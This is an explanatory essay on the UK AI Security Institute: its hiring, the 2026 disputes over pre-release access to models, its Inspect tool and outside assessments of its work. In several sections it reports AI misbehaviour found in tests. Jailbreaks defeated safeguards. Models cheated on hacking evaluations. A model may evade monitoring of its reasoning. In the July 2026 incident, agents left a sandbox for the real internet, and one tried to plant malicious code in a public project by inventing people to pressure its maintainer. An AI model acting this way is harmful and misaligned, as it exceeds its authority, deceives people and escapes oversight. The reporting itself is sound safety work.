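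The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists the most senior of these appointments, 15 people at the Institute with the pay or grade of a civil service director. Some had management jobs, such as head of alignment or chief information security officer, but others were software and research engineers, who would rarely be paid at that level elsewhere in government.

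The exemption made it quicker to bring experts in, but all 15 appointments were temporary, lasting 24 months. The first will end in 2027, when the Institute will have to replace these people or find another way to keep them.

### Who came and who left

When Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, one candidate told them they might get some good people but probably never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, started at the Institute in April 2024.

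Irving's reasons for joining fit Hogarth's claim that government could compete on mission. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices when the market pushed them to hurry. He thought technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than safety work in general. He had also been uncomfortable doing safety research inside a company, because the same work speeds up AI progress. All but one of the many people he consulted told him to take the government job.

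Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving the Institute to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a non-profit that does alignment research. He called the Institute his favourite job to date and stayed on as an adviser. In June he told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that many safety researchers at AI companies "should leave and join governments". He argued that the companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government or a non-profit, and that colleagues would pick up some of the work of those who left. He added that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

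Irving is well placed to judge this because he has worked at two of the companies and in government, but he is not neutral. He had just joined a non-profit that was also recruiting, and the argument applies equally well to joining a non-profit.

Several others stayed only briefly. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, returned to university work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October 2023, had left by February. Gal has also left. Krueger, Chowdhury and Irving did not leave for AI companies, which is mildly encouraging for Hogarth, but a few well-known people are a poor guide to whether the Institute can keep its engineers.

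Jade Leung is the best example of someone who stayed. She joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led governance work, and became the Institute's chief technology officer the following spring. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced her as vice-chair and also named her security adviser to the new AI Taskforce.

### Does a central team share what it knows?

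Lawrence supported the idea of a taskforce but warned the Lords about its form. He drew on research into "absorptive capacity", meaning how well an organisation takes in outside ideas, and described two approaches.

One way to organise experts is to put them in the teams that do the everyday work. Lawrence had seen this at Amazon while working on machine learning for its supply chain. The experts there worked with people who understood the problem and felt responsible for it. Without such people, he said, a company ends up installing things that don't work. The other way is to gather the experts in a central group to work on a few specific challenges. He thought this was much better for taking in deep technical knowledge quickly, but that such a group "really struggles to distribute that expertise" to everyone else. A central group therefore has to choose its projects very carefully.

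He also asked why the Taskforce wasn't in the Ministry of Defence if its work was mainly about security, since the Americans had put a recent task force of their own in their defence department. And he was nervous about how much attention the Taskforce was getting, given that Britain's main public research funder was spending about £7 billion a year.

The central group was probably the right choice for testing frontier models. Few people can do the work, they need the same computers and secure access to models, and they learn from each other. Spreading ten researchers across ten departments in 2023 would have left each department with one person and no laboratory.

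Lawrence's warning applies more strongly to Hogarth's other ambition, which was to make AI useful to the public. Hogarth told the Lords he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and also saw "a tangible benefit in day-to-day life", and he listed applying AI to public services as one use of the money. Lawrence had chaired a group that collected ideas for the Taskforce, and some of the best involved working closely with government call centres. The research areas the Institute now lists, from cyberattacks to human influence, all concern risk.

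Some of the expertise has since spread through people changing jobs. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Ilott left to become DSIT's interim director general for AI. In July 2026 the government launched the AI Taskforce, which Leung now advises and the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance chairs. Saran (2026), in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, wrote that the taskforce borrowed from the country's experience with Covid. Ilott is running it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Two of the people who built Hogarth's team have taken what they learned to the Prime Minister's office, but that expertise is still far from reaching the call centres.

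## What has the government's own expertise achieved, and how have outsiders judged it?

The Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced AI models by the spring of 2026, according to the annual report DSIT (2026) published in July. The department called the Institute the world's leading government body for AI safety and security research. DSIT was praising its own institute, but most outside critics of the arrangement accept that the staff are good. Their main worry is that the Institute sees new models only when others allow it.

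### From basic jailbreaks to simulated break-ins

The Institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests it had run in April on public language models. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and how well a model could act on its own. In some fields the models gave out knowledge that people could use for good or harm, and in others they performed poorly. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, got past the safeguards. The tests didn't require special access, so a good university team could have found the same things.

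The AI Security Institute's later results would be harder to get elsewhere. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of testing. Success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Safeguards also improved, but unevenly. For some kinds of harmful request, the effort an expert needed for a jailbreak differed forty-fold between two models released six months apart. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. In April 2026 they reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish their 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

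The Institute also recommends fixes to the developers. In a written answer in March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, said the Institute's tests had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), policy writers Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number found before release in the dozens, citing DSIT's annual report. A count like this is limited evidence because it doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

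### A second opinion on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute and OpenAI published different findings about the same model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. In a separate safety overview, it wrote that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. On 28 September the Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had authorised more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, so the damage can spread to everyone who installs it.

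Both findings can be true, because a model may break fewer rules in total and still break one of the more serious ones more often. But a minister who had read only OpenAI's overall conclusion would have had no reason to worry about this kind of attack in particular. This supports Hogarth's case better than anything he could show the Lords in 2023, although the evidence comes from simulations and does not establish how often Astra would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI was not hiding bad news, since the same overview acknowledged that models like Astra might be able to evade the company's monitoring of their reasoning when instructed to.

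A government tester can also run the same test on rival companies' models. In July 2026 the Institute compared the hacking abilities of open models with those of the best closed ones. The latest open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials need this figure to estimate how long it will be before everyone has access to a dangerous ability that a company's safeguards now restrict. A developer could publish a similar comparison, but readers would have good reason to question its choice of tests.

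### Inspect

The Institute's most widely used product may be Inspect, a software library for building evaluations. Testers use it to write a task, give the model tools, hold a conversation over several turns and score the result, sometimes by having a second model grade the first. In spring 2024 the Institute made Inspect free for anyone to use and modify, and Hogarth wrote at the time that he wasn't sure how common it was "for governments to ship open-source software". The Institute added dozens of ready-made tests that November, and in June 2026 it released more of the engineering behind its own evaluations.

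Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes now use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. They think it could become the standard tool for both companies and public bodies. Unlike the Institute's test results, Inspect doesn't depend on access to unreleased models, so people would still use it if every company stopped sharing them.

### Access by permission

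The Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on the voluntary promise of access that the companies made in June 2023. That promise was slow to produce results. In 2024, Politico and other outlets reported that the Institute was struggling to get models before release. In an upbeat update that May, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies", but he cited only one frontier model that his team had tested before its release.

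Access then improved. In late 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, before release. By July DSIT reported access agreements with the major frontier developers.

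In the exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the peer who replied to the minister raised a different problem, that President Trump had just given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off both models from everyone who was not an American citizen. The American government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July, but the order had shown that British access could depend on that government as well as on the companies.

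### The dispute of September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to the Institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no reason. The British government avoided criticising the company and pointed out that the Institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

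An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. Asked to explain the request, a senior official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

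The security argument is plausible. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them, and a government may want to fix its own first. But Britain could make the same argument, and the request left British officials waiting for a model that might be used against British systems.

The White House reversed its decision on or shortly before 11 October, when the Telegraph reported the change. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, but that is the time between Politico's first report and the Telegraph's, and it understates the gap. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 forty days before the reversal. The reversal also only permitted the companies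 to share their models, so testers may have received them later.

Policy analysts disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Before the White House request was public, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called Anthropic's decision "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relies on the government's Institute for more than two years "is unserious". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, saw a loss for safety in general, because the Institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. The October reversal is only weak evidence against McBride's prediction, because the White House changed its mind in 17 days and could do so again.

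### Would a law fix it?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 decision by saying that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent safety testing compulsory.

British ministers have so far declined to give the Institute statutory powers. When an MP asked about this in July 2025, Feryal Clark, a junior minister under Kyle, replied that the job of overseeing AI should mostly fall to the regulators Britain already has, each dealing with the uses in its own field. A medical regulator, for example, would deal with an AI tool that diagnoses patients. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer in October when asked about binding regulatory functions. The approach makes sense for a diagnostic tool but is a poor fit for the models the Institute tests, because an unreleased general-purpose model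 has no single use and nobody outside the company is using it yet.

A law would help with a company that simply preferred not to share. It would help much less in a dispute like September's. If British law required Anthropic to hand over a model and the American government told it not to, Anthropic would probably listen to the government of the country where it is based, and might delay its British release. The European Union does have a binding AI law, and its cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1 at that point either. (That agency is not the body that enforces the law, so the comparison is a rough one.)

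The Institute could also lose some of the help it now gets if companies were forced to cooperate. Companies regard the Institute as a trusted partner, so they let its staff switch off safety filters that ordinary users can't. A law could require this too, but it would be hard to write one that made companies' engineers answer questions promptly.

Hogarth wanted a state that doesn't have to take a company's word for what its systems can do. Britain has largely achieved this for public and open models. It also has the people to test unreleased models, but it needs the company's permission and, lately, the US government's. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, ministers and the public, but can't stop the release.

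### When the Institute's own test went wrong

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the Institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of its research systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The data came from a routine hacking test in which AI agents were supposed to break into a simulated network, but some had gone onto the real internet instead. The Institute stopped the test within about an hour of the alert and published an account on 4 August.

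The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

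The Institute's own choices were partly to blame. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do at full strength. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without the agent going beyond its limits. OpenAI noted in its own account that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed for three days because the Institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The Institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

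The Institute also had some warning. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it published a finding that models cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

Other testers and developers had similar trouble that summer, so the problem was not unique to government. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) placed the incident in a growing string of such disclosures. But the incident does show that government needs a wider range of expertise. In 2023 Hogarth talked mostly about hiring researchers who could get the best out of a model. A team that does this well with a model like Mythos 5 is running something dangerous, so it also needs security engineers, live monitoring and people to check whether last year's precautions are still good enough. The stakes are also different for a public body. If a company's test attacks a stranger,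 the company has a problem with that person, but if the Institute's test does so, the British state has attacked a member of the public, possibly in another country.

The Institute has since tightened its controls on internet access. It published a security update on 1 October and a study of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. It also said it intended to have METR, the non-profit evaluator, independently review the incident. That was the right decision, since the argument that AI companies should not mark their own homework applies to governments as well.

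### The outside verdicts

Cavanaugh and Camilleri are the most favourable of the recent critics. They call the Institute "highly effective" and cite the flaws it has found, the spread of its software and the technical talent it has attracted on government pay. They object to how much of its work centres on seeing models before release, which they think it can no longer take for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't need a company's permission. They suggest it could help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, for example by setting the requirements firms must meet to check AI in critical infrastructure. It could also lead research on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Because the Institute belongs to neither AI superpower, they see it as a possible honest broker between the two.

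This is a sensible precaution, but it would not replace what the Institute might lose. Certifying testing firms is useful, but an ordinary standards body could learn to do it, and a minister wouldn't learn from it what next month's model can do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn the Institute against stretching its staff too thinly, for instance by becoming a research funder, which it already partly is. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 projects, with £27 million from a coalition of funders.

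In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, written for Parliament's magazine The House, Ros Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but described it as "treading a delicate path". Its position is difficult because it was designed not to regulate, yet the more alarming its findings are, the stronger the case becomes for rules on the companies that lend it their models.

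David Krueger, who helped set up the Taskforce, is more sceptical of the approach. He now says that it is very hard for a government to reach technical parity with the companies, and he calls for firmer regulation. The Institute's record suggests that parity matters more for some jobs than for others. Its testers have found flaws in every system they have tried without being able to build any of them. But showing that a model is safe is much harder than showing that it has a flaw. A team with less access and less compute than the developer will struggle to do it, and the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in 2024 that evaluations alone could not show safety. Krueger's argument is therefore strongest against the hope that good testing will make regulation unnecessary.

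Members of Parliament have had a more basic complaint, that the Institute was slow to respond to them. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July, and nobody had confirmed the request until that week. De Zoete had only arrived in August and the Institute was busy with the aftermath of its incident, which may explain the delay. Still, the state's own experts are supposed to inform lawmakers, and a Commons committee should not have to wait two months for an answer.

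### Australia

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. In May 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the British one agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. There is stronger evidence that governments copied the British institution than that Hogarth's reasoning persuaded them, but a country that sets up its own testers has accepted his main point.

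A government then has to decide how much to spend. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, has argued for much larger funding for the Australian institute. Britain has set aside £240 million for its own over the four years to 2030. A smaller country can save money by using Inspect and reading British results, but if it can't check those results, it depends on another government instead of on the companies, as Britain experienced in September 2026.
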